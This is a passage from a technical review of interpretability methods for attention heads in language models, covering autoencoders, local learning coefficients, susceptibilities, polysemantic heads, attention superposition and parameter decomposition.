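The autoencoders for GPT-2 small averaged 3 to 21 active features per token. Replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction avoided 76% to 99% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the layer. Zeroing can do a lot of damage, so even avoiding 80% of the increase may leave a noticeable error. In a sample of 30 features per layer, the researchers judged about 80% interpretable. An autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2B needed 90 active features and avoided 75% of the increase in loss.

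Many of the features specialise in particular words. One feature in a two-layer model activates when the current token appeared earlier in the text, followed by "board". It helps the model predict "board" again, as an induction head would, but only for that word. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found only 68 cases where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive, often because another word was a stronger candidate for repetition.

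MIB did not directly test this method, because the autoencoders that performed poorly in it were trained on the residual stream. But this method's features also come from activations alone, so they may reflect patterns in the texts that do not correspond to units in the model's weights. A researcher can use a feature's slices to narrow a weight search to the W_V and W_O of the heads with the largest shares. The slices do not explain why those heads attended to the tokens they copied from, so the researcher still has to examine the QK circuit separately.

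## What does perturbing the weights of one head reveal?

Singular vectors, DAS and autoencoders all identify particular directions. A researcher can also perturb a head's weights at random many times and record how the model's loss changes. This measures how tightly the loss constrains that head's weights, and on which texts, but doesn't identify a direction. Most of this research comes from one organisation, Timaeus, and three of the main studies use the same small model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

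### Counting the ways the weights can move

The *local learning coefficient*, λ, describes how much freedom the weights have near their trained values, w*. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the trained model's loss, and measure the volume they fill. As t shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and λ is the rate:

```
λ  =  - log2 [ volume(t / 2) / volume(t) ]        as t approaches zero
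```

Here are the values for some models with one or two weights, a and b, trained to zero:

```
loss = a²                      |a| must stay below t^(1/2)    λ = 1/2
loss = a² + b²                 the loss constrains both       λ = 1
loss = a², b has no effect     b can take any value           λ = 1/2
loss = a⁴                      |a| must stay below t^(1/4)    λ = 1/4
```

A weight that the loss constrains in the ordinary way adds 1/2 to the coefficient λ, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. The fourth case adds an amount in between, because the loss is so flat near zero that a can move further before the loss rises. A low coefficient therefore means that the weights can move in many ways without harming the model. For a head of GPT-2 small, the redundant changes of basis alone limit λ to half of 188,416, or 94,208.

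The coefficient can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve the remaining error. Unlike the captured share of a direction, its exact value doesn't change if a researcher multiplies W_Q by 3 and divides W_K by 3.

### Estimating the coefficient for one head

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a real model, so researchers estimate λ from random samples of nearby weights:

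```
probability of sampling w  ∝  exp( -nβ · L(w)  -  (γ/2) · ||w - w*||² )

estimate of λ  =  nβ · ( average of L(w) over the samples  -  L(w*) )
```

L is the loss on a set of texts, nβ sets how strongly the sampling avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it stays near w*. For the one-weight model with loss a² and γ = 0, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct answer.

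To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats this step:

```
step  =  (ε/2) · ( -nβ · gradient of L  -  γ · (w - w*) )  +  √ε · random noise
```

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted this to single heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They project every step onto the head's own weights, using the operation P_V from the earlier discussion of captured shares, so all other weights stay frozen. The result is the *weight-refined* coefficient. They set nβ to 30, so perturbations that raise the loss by 0.1 on average give an estimate of 3.

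The *data-refined* coefficient uses a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, both to guide the steps and to measure the loss. Researchers can combine the two refinements to estimate how much information about code one head's weights hold.

### How heads diverge during training

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text from varied sources. Using attention patterns and ablations, they first sorted the heads into types (the second layer is layer 1):

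| Type | Heads | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L0H1, L0H4 | Attend to the token before |
| Current-token | L0H5 | Attends to the current token |
| Induction | L1H6, L1H7 | Continue repeated text |
| Multigram | The other eleven | Predict common sequences, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from" |

They then estimated each head's coefficient at many points in training. The curves started out alike and separated later, but heads of the same type had curves of similar height and shape. Four clustering algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the rest of layer 1. In that layer, multigram heads that had memorised more sequences also tended to have higher coefficients, as expected if λ measures how much information a head holds. The induction and bracket-matching heads, which follow a simple rule, had low coefficients.

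The match was weaker in layer 0, where splitting the curves into two clusters grouped one multigram head, L0H0, with the previous-token and current-token heads. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by eye, because the usual measures of cluster quality worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. A better test used three more models trained from different random starting points. Clusters fitted to the first model mostly sorted the other models' heads correctly, though in one of them the current-token head did not stand out.

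Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. The method therefore needs copies of the model saved throughout training, which many developers don't release.

The saved copies also showed heads changing roles. At step 8,500, ablating L0H0 harmed the prediction of "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", but by the end of training L1H0 had taken over that role. L0H7 at first completed words such as "transactions" and later helped close brackets.

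To study this shift, the researchers used a one-layer transformer's predictions as the data, so that the coefficient reflected only simple patterns. The coefficient began to fall in the layer 0 multigram heads while it was still rising in layer 1. They guessed that the layer 0 heads were switching from handling simple sequences to supporting the heads above them. The coefficient indicated which heads were changing but not whether they were connected, so the researchers tested their guess with path patching. Removing the layer 0 multigram heads' contribution to L1H5, a bracket-matching head, raised the loss on nested brackets late in training. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.

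### Code separates two similar heads

At the end of training, the two induction heads, L1H6 and L1H7, had almost identical coefficients on ordinary text. On code from GitHub, L1H6's coefficient was much higher than L1H7's. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues predicted that L1H6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code.

The researchers checked this by mean-ablating each head and looking at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For L1H6, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. They also checked timing, because the code curve for L1H6 peaked several thousand steps after the one for L1H7. They ablated each induction head in turn throughout training and measured how much the model still gained from earlier text. The gains that depended on L1H6 also appeared later.

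Ablation alone would have found much of this structure. Ranking the heads by final coefficient gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the damage from resampling ablation, which takes less compute. But the coefficient distinguished L1H6 and L0H5 more clearly, while ablation revealed L0H0's unusual behaviour early in training, when it attended mainly to spaces.

The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight, also separated some types of head, but its curves were noisier and the groups in layer 1 were less distinct. At the minimum, the second derivative is zero both for a weight a whose loss is a⁴ and for a weight that has no effect, so it cannot distinguish the two.

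### Susceptibilities

Refining the coefficient by dataset shows that a head matters for code, but not for which tokens. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, calculate a separate number for each head and each token in its context, called a *susceptibility*:

```
χ  =  - Cov( L(w) - L(w*),  ℓ(w) - L(w) )
```

L is again the average loss, ℓ is the loss on the one token, and w varies over random perturbations of the head. Here is an illustration with three perturbations:

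```
                                      1      2      3       χ
rise in average loss                0.1    0.2    0.3
loss on token A minus average       0.0    0.2    0.4    -0.013
loss on token B minus average       0.3    0.1   -0.1    +0.013
```

Perturbations that harm the model overall harm token A even more, so its susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and call this *expression*. Token B becomes easier to predict relative to the average as the model gets worse, which suggests that the head makes it harder to predict, and they call this *suppression*. In their main analysis they subtract each head's average over all tokens, so each sign is relative to what is typical for that head.

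A susceptibility is also proportional to how fast the head's average loss under perturbation would change if the token in that context became slightly more common in the texts.

Susceptibilities depend on context as well as on the token. In scientific papers, "to" had a positive susceptibility for L0H0 when it was an ordinary word and a negative one when it was part of a typesetting command for an arrow.

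### What the small components separate

Baker and colleagues used the same 3-million-parameter model and took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, legal opinions, emails and mathematics problems. For each layer, they made a table of susceptibilities with a row per token and a column per head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns across heads that account for the most variance.

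| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, closing brackets and repeated text from word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit from the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Several bracket-matching heads from most others |

The first component is nearly the same for every head, so it can't help a researcher choose between them. Baker and colleagues interpret it as the model having learned where words begin and end.

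Part of it may instead come from how they estimate the covariance, which is an average of products minus a product of averages. They calculate most of these averages by perturbing one head, but take the average of ℓ − L from runs that perturb every weight in the model. That average is the same for all heads, so it adds a shared pattern to every column of the table.

The second component is more useful for localisation. It was positive for the five heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit (L0H1, L0H4, L0H5, L1H6 and L1H7) and negative for all the others. On the data side, it ranged from repeated text to word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses repeated text while the remaining heads suppress it.

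The same separation appeared in all four training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small share of variance. The claim about suppression is weaker because principal components must be orthogonal. The first component weights all heads about equally, so the second has to give some heads positive values and others negative ones.

Other measurements don't clearly support the labels "expression" and "suppression" either. For two heads on two datasets, susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the change in each token's loss after zeroing the head. Baker and colleagues regard this as evidence that the method adds something new, but it also means a large susceptibility doesn't show that the model needs the head for that token. They also found no consistent relationship between each head's average susceptibility for a word and the head's direct effect on that word's score.

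In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model's susceptibilities through training. They used the 16 values for each token as coordinates and drew maps that place tokens with similar values close together. The maps were similar across four training runs. Repeated text moved away from other tokens as the induction circuit formed. Spaces and line breaks also formed a separate group, which the researchers link to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting them. Here the method has a modest advantage over ablating heads on a chosen task, because nobody had thought to test for the counting of spaces.

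### Larger models

The method's cost rises with the number of heads, because each head needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to measure all 384 heads in Pythia-410M at one point in training, and about $5,000 for the 384 in Pythia-1.4B. They report that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated coefficients for whole models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which takes only one set of samples per model.

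*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters of tokens that affected the heads in similar ways. One cluster contained opening brackets in function calls such as "f(x)", and another contained opening brackets in option labels such as "(a)". About half of the clusters matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M.

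Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, to see whether the clusters were specific to the small model. Tokens from the same cluster still tended to be near one another, while random sets of tokens did not. But when the researchers searched for clusters from scratch in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. They suggest that sampling may be harder with more weights, or that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which blurs the groups. They note that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

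These clusters group tokens rather than heads. They suggest that a model handles two kinds of bracket differently, but a researcher would still have to compare the susceptibilities of individual heads to find out where in the model this happens.

### Comparing inputs with the loss kernel

The *loss kernel* drops the choice of head altogether. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, perturb all the weights and calculate how the losses on two inputs, z and z′, vary together:

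```
K(z, z')  =  Cov( ℓ(z; w),  ℓ(z'; w) )
```

If the same perturbations harm both inputs, the model probably uses some of the same weights for them. If a model solves two tasks with entirely separate weights, the covariance between the tasks should be zero.

Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem were close to zero, while those between two problems of the same kind were much larger. This matches the prediction, but doesn't prove that the two operations use separate weights, since effects in shared weights can also cancel. The researchers say they don't know the model's mechanisms well enough to check.

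They also applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. The resulting groups resembled a standard hierarchy of categories, with animals separated from objects and dogs from birds. These experiments perturb the whole network, so they can suggest that two inputs share a mechanism but not which layer or head contains it. A researcher who has already chosen a head could calculate the same covariance by perturbing that head alone.

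### Errors in the estimates

All of these methods depend on the samples being representative of the weights around w*. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing proofs of the samplers' accuracy rely on assumptions that neural networks probably violate. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. They chose these networks, which multiply an input by several matrices in a row, because their exact coefficients are known.

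Plain SGLD could give accurate averages only in a narrow range of step sizes, and many individual runs in that range failed. It consistently underestimated the coefficient at the points where the weights had the most freedom. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated coefficients for single heads in a four-layer transformer without MLPs. The variant gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the variant failed visibly, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used plain SGLD, as did Baker and colleagues, so their conclusions depend more on the ablation checks and repeated training runs than on the exact estimates. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking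 of the heads more than the estimates themselves.

The estimator also assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss. If it isn't, the samples can drift towards weights with a lower loss, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to check this assumption, and that it is unlikely to hold partway through training, where most of their estimates come from. It is also doubtful for the code results, because training minimised the loss on mixed text, not on code. When Baker and colleagues compare datasets, they reduce this problem by mixing in only 10% of the new text.

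### What freezing the other heads hides

Perturbing one head at a time leaves out every change that involves two heads together. Suppose that weight a belongs to head 1 and weight b to head 2, and that both are zero after training. The coefficients would be:

```
                     head 1 alone    head 2 alone    both together
loss = (a + b)²          1/2             1/2              1/2
loss = (a · b)²           0               0               1/2
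```

In the first case, raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, but perturbing one head at a time cannot test this. The two single-head results add up to 1, twice the true value. In the second case, each head seems to have no effect, because its weight matters only when the other head's weight has also changed. A mechanism spread over several heads could produce either error.

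The researcher can avoid this by sampling several heads together, as Wang, Hoogland and colleagues did for the two induction heads, but must decide in advance which ones to combine. The estimator works for any set of weights, whether or not they form a natural unit. The clusters of training curves therefore show that heads differ from one another, but not that a head is the right unit to measure. A researcher could test that by repeating the analysis on sets of weights of the same size, each drawn at random from several heads. If their curves formed equally clear groups, the clustering would be no evidence for dividing the model into heads.

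## Does one head do one job, and does one job stay in one head?

Searching the weights of a single head makes most sense if the head has only one job and no other unit does part of it. If the head has other jobs too, the search will also return directions unrelated to the behaviour (a *false inclusion*). If other heads do part of the job, the search will miss their weights (an *omission*).

Experiments on a single task can't reveal a head's other jobs. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls studying how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. Clear patterns appeared quickly, but the same components often did mainly other things on ordinary text.

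### A head with three jobs

*HeadVis* (2026) describes a tool for studying heads on a broad sample of text. The tool shows where a head attends most strongly, and splits each match score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. Luger, Kamath and colleagues used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024.

Earlier research had linked one early-layer head to line width. In text with lines of a fixed length, the head attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model work out how long the lines are. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours:

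- **Years.** The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words.** The tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second piece to the first.

They then applied principal component analysis to the head's queries, keys and outputs, and the behaviours formed separate clusters in all three. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters only as a source of hypotheses, because activations can differ in ways that don't affect attention. They propose a stronger test but did not run it. It would split the head into three simpler heads and check whether these together reproduce the original.

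Looking at examples also did not show exactly when each behaviour occurs. Varying the year in a fixed prompt showed that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

A weight search on this head risks false inclusion, because a researcher studying line width could easily find a direction that affects years. Randomly perturbing the whole head would mix the three jobs unless the researcher measured the loss separately on texts that involve each one. The separate clusters make the problem easier to handle, because a weight change that reads only from the line-break cluster should leave the other two behaviours mostly intact.

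If a head does several jobs, that does not mean other heads share any of them. A head can write to many directions in the residual stream, so later units can distinguish its jobs from its output alone. An MLP neuron writes to only one direction, so if it responds to several unrelated things, later units need information from other neurons to distinguish which one occurred. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head does its three jobs alone.

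### One job that looks like many

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found heads in the same model that select answers to multiple-choice questions. These heads attend to the option where a "correct answer" feature is active and copy its letter. Kamath and colleagues warned that their labels describe what a head does on the prompt they studied, and that the head probably has other roles on other prompts.

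When Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head's queries, keys and outputs did not separate into clusters. In each example they studied, the OV circuit copied whatever the attended token stored, and the QK circuit matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a place where the model was about to mention it. The head did both in multiple-choice questions, sentiment labelling and dialogue between two speakers.

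These examples activated entirely different features, so they could still have been separate jobs. To test this, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, even though those features were nearly orthogonal to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. The key weights therefore map different kinds of relevant content to similar keys. When they repeated the test on the line-width head with a feature for years, the nearby features were all about years.

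Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they are not fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text. Olah distinguishes a mislabelled neuron from one that does several jobs. If a neuron labelled as a golden retriever detector turns out to respond to floppy ears in several breeds, the label was wrong, but the neuron still does one thing.

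If the head has one general job, a direction that affects both dialogue and multiple-choice answers is not a false inclusion, because both behaviours use the same mechanism. But the head would fail a test of specificity to multiple-choice questions, and a researcher who changed its weights to alter those answers might also change how the model handles dialogue.

### A mechanism that the tokens hide

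Luger and colleagues only partly understand a third head, from the middle layers. It often attends between places, people and teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. This suggested that the head attends between things that do not belong together.

They tested the idea on 185 sentences that listed five cities and called them "all cities in" some country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The head's weights help explain why:

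| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

Luger and colleagues subtracted the average country query and the average city key before comparing queries and keys. W_Q and W_K turn a positive similarity into a negative one, so the head attends less to a country's own cities. The researchers call this *same-set suppression*.

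On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some examples did not involve places, and others showed attention between places in the same region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the third head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on an unrelated "a". The strongest feature pair linked Ivory Coast to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and copied information about Zambia into the residual stream at the "a". The third head was responding to that information, which someone reading only the tokens couldn't see.

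When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell to 0.08. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This supports same-set suppression, but 0.27 is far below 0.87, so the rule does not explain why attention from "Ivory" was so strong.

Searching this head's QK circuit could recover the reversed similarity but would miss the earlier head that placed the information about Zambia. False inclusion is harder to assess because Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places, and can't cleanly separate that part from the rest.

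### How common are heads with several jobs?

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used their attention-output autoencoders to estimate how many heads in GPT-2 small do more than one job. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features to which that head contributed the largest share. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

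The autoencoder features for head L10H2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes the random-looking strings at the end of some web addresses. In a check that did not use the autoencoders, ablating L10H2 increased the loss on a separate test set for each task more than ablating any other head in layer 10.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it depends on one researcher's judgement of which features are related. The answer-selection head shows that apparently unrelated features can belong to one general job. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because a head whose ten main features are related may also do another job that those features don't capture.

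Researchers can now check whether a head does other jobs before they search its weights. Neuronpedia's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (2026) announced a public version of HeadVis that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Attention superposition

Neural networks can represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Attention superposition* is the hypothesis that a layer similarly has more attention mechanisms than heads and spreads each one across several heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2023) proposed this after experiments with tiny one-layer transformers.

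Those transformers had to learn rules like "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", which a single head can't learn without also making "keep in bay" more likely. Two months later, another edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) explained how two heads can avoid this error. In terms of the "keep" example, one head attends to the current word and always raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The other head attends to "keep" if it occurs earlier, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current word and cancels the first head's output:

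```
                          head A    head B    score for "mind"
"keep ... in"               +4         0            +4
"in" without "keep"         +4        -4             0
```

Viewed alone, head A would seem to predict "mind" after every "in", and head B would seem to suppress "mind" whenever "keep" is absent. The full rule is visible only when both heads are considered together. In practice, training did not separate the two roles so cleanly, and each head learned part of the rules. After working out this solution, the researchers were no longer certain that superposition was the best description of it.

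A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), gave clearer evidence that superposition is possible. It had to reproduce five mechanisms, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, using only two heads. For each mechanism k, training chose two numbers, m_1k and m_2k, which set how much of it went into each head:

```
pattern of head h      =  sum over k of  m_hk · pattern_k
OV matrix of head h    =  sum over k of  m_hk · OV_k
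```

Each head applies its pattern and its OV matrix together, so the output also contains unwanted combinations, such as the pattern of mechanism 1 with the OV matrix of mechanism 2. Multiplying out the sums gives this combination a strength of m_11 · m_12 + m_21 · m_22, the dot product of the two mechanisms' pairs of numbers. The dot product is zero if the pairs are at right angles, but five pairs can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions.

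Suppose that the five pairs have length one and are evenly spaced around a circle. The heads would then hold these shares of each mechanism:

| Mechanism | m_1 | m_2 | Share in head 1 | Share in head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 10% | 90% |

Searching for mechanism 3 in head 1 would miss 35% of the mechanism and could return directions that belong to the other four.

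The mechanisms in the trained model formed a geometric pattern much like those that features form in superposition. But this generally happened only when most entries in the OV matrices were zero. The experiment also supplied the model with the five attention patterns, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys. The toy model therefore shows that superposition can work, but not that language models use it.

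### Forcing each feature into one head

To look for attention superposition in a real language model, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained *multitoken transcoders* on an 18-layer transformer in 2025. A multitoken transcoder learns features that predict a layer's output from its input. Unlike the features of an attention-output autoencoder, these features show which tokens the information comes from as well as where it goes. It works in three steps:

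1. Calculate how active each feature is at every token, f(j).
2. Move that activity to other tokens, using a mixture of the attention patterns of the layer's real heads.
3. Multiply the moved activity by the feature's output vector, and add up the results for all features.

The second step gives each feature a fixed set of *head loadings*, c_h:

```
moved activity at token i  =  sum over heads h of  c_h · ( sum over j of  weight_h(i, j) · f(j) )
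```

Jermyn and colleagues compared this with a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. If each mechanism belonged to one head, the restriction should have done little harm.

Jermyn and colleagues call this a moderate update towards attention superposition. They ask readers to treat all the results in *Progress on Attention* like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The comparison also has a weakness, because a feature that can mix heads can subtract one head's pattern from another's, which a single-head feature cannot do. Many of the features did this to attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and Jermyn and colleagues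 did not know what this achieved.

A feature can also use several heads because those heads do similar things. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and many had nearly identical loadings. If several heads share one job, a single-head search would miss some of what is there, but the sharing is superposition only if the layer also has more mechanisms than heads.

### A test with thousands of small heads

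A separate group reached a similar result with a different method. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small heads, or *units*. Each unit writes to only one direction, and only 64 can be active at a token. They then calculated how much each original head contributed to each unit, and counted how many heads it took to account for more than 90% of the unit's output:

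| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

By this measure, searching a single head would miss little of the mechanism for half of the units. The threshold is strict, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head still counts as needing at least two. He and colleagues also report that 25% of units are spread over several heads, but this matches only the units that need three or more. Some of the spread again comes from similar heads. One unit that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7, both induction heads.

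The number of units may not match the number of jobs, because the method can split one job across several units. When Llama 3.1 8B completed "36 + 62 =", three units in layer 16 carried the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. These could be three jobs, or one number-fetching job that the method split up because each unit can write to only one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that multitoken transcoders and attention-output autoencoders have the same limitation, and may split a broad behaviour such as copying into many features.

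A single job may also need many directions inside a head. When He and colleagues made the units' queries and keys narrower than the original 64 dimensions, performance fell sharply. Jermyn and colleagues had little success rebuilding attention patterns from a small number of rank-one query-key features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella found one to four singular terms in the IOI heads that explain attention on individual prompts, so a search limited to those terms could miss directions that the same job uses on other texts.

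Luger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Progress on Attention*, wrote in 2026 that they suspect attention superposition but have no confirmed example in a real language model. The experiments with transcoders and small heads provide statistics over thousands of features, whereas a confirmed example would be one behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but is clear from several together. The heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 break lines don't qualify, because each one is understandable by itself.

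### Mechanisms that span layers

A mechanism could also span several layers, and then searching every head in one layer would miss part of it. Jermyn and colleagues tested this on layers 4 and 10 of their 18-layer model, the layers with the clearest induction heads. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer's value vectors, and another on the value vectors of both layers together. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

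Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that representations cross layers, but it is weaker evidence that a single mechanism does. A value vector holds what a head can read from a token, and the residual stream carries much of the same information from layer 4 to layer 10. If the heads in both layers read the same 20 features, separate autoencoders would need 20 features each and a joint one only 20 in total, even if the layers used those features for unrelated purposes. To show that one mechanism spans both layers, a researcher would have to intervene on the parts in layers 4 and 10 separately and together.

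### Are induction heads an exception?

In online comments that predate these experiments, Olah argued that some heads mostly do one job. He wrote that most induction heads at least primarily do induction, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case, especially in larger models. He based this on informally looking at how the heads behave on many random texts, and said he had not tested it rigorously.

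Olah accepts that attention superposition can occur. He expects that in a model with enough capacity, the most important mechanisms will have their own heads, while less important ones share. He also argues that a head with several jobs can still be useful if all but one are minor, because the minor jobs will interfere only slightly with an analysis of the main one. For a weight search, this would make false inclusions less likely in an induction head than in the line-width head.

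Some apparent counterexamples are variations on induction. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which ended an earlier line. Its QK circuit matches the "ee" sound instead of the exact word, and its OV circuit copies the line break as an ordinary induction head's would. This fits Olah's view, though the term "induction head" is too narrow for this head if it means exact repetition.

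But even a head with one main function may share it with other heads. Kissane and colleagues found that two induction heads in GPT-2 small split this task by length of repeat. L5H5 attends to the expected next token after a single repeated token, while L5H1 attends to it much more strongly when at least two tokens in a row repeat. When they changed one of the earlier tokens in real texts with longer repeats, so that only one token still matched, L5H1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's remained at 0.43. Searching only L5H5 would therefore miss much of how the model handles longer repeats.

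One case of induction in Claude Haiku 3.5 involved many more heads. After an earlier mention of "Aunt Sally", the model completes "Aunt" with "Sally", partly because a feature marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. To stop this completion, Kamath and colleagues had to remove the feature from the QK circuits of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads.

Some of these heads may normally contribute little. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate by attending to it instead. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Freezing the other heads helps separate the heads that normally carry the name from those that take over only after an intervention.

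## Which weight directions appear when head boundaries are ignored?

*Parameter decomposition* writes the model's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, each of which may span several heads. The method trains the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any one text. It does not assume that a piece lies in a single head, so if one does, that is a result of the search.

### Components as large as the model

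*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method in this line of work, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component is a direction in the space of all the network's parameters and can span any heads and layers. Training encourages the components to sum to the original weights, and encourages each component to consist of low-rank matrices in few layers. To limit how many components are used, APD scores each one with a gradient, runs the network on the sum of the k highest-scoring components, and trains them to reproduce the original output.

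One test used a toy network that stores five features in two numbers. Its weight matrix has two rows and one column per feature, so the natural pieces are five matrices, each with a single non-zero column. Singular value decomposition cannot produce all five, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular terms. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, but the columns it found were about 11% too short and training was unstable.

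Another toy network had to compute 100 simple functions with two layers of 25 neurons each. Most APD components matched one function and used neurons in both layers, though more components mixed two functions than in a one-layer version.

### Random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three obstacles to using APD on larger models. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The results depend heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Gradient-based estimates of a component's contribution can also be wrong, as in attribution patching.

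Their method, SPD, replaces the full-length components with subcomponents, the rank-one matrices built from an input-side vector r and an output-side vector w. Each belongs to one weight matrix, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. Small neural networks predict how much the model needs each subcomponent on a given input. This *causal importance*, g, runs from 0 to 1 and limits how far SPD may ablate the subcomponent:

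```
masked W  =  sum over subcomponents c of  m_c · r_c^T · w_c
m_c       =  g_c + (1 - g_c) · s_c          s_c is a random number from 0 to 1
```

The subcomponent stays intact if g is 1, but may keep any fraction of its strength, including none, if g is 0. Training penalises both high values of g and any change the random ablations cause in the model's output.

Testing many combinations of subcomponents matters because their effects can cancel. Suppose subcomponent A raises a word's score by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removed them together could label both unimportant. Removing A alone lowers the score by 3, which shows that the output depends on A.

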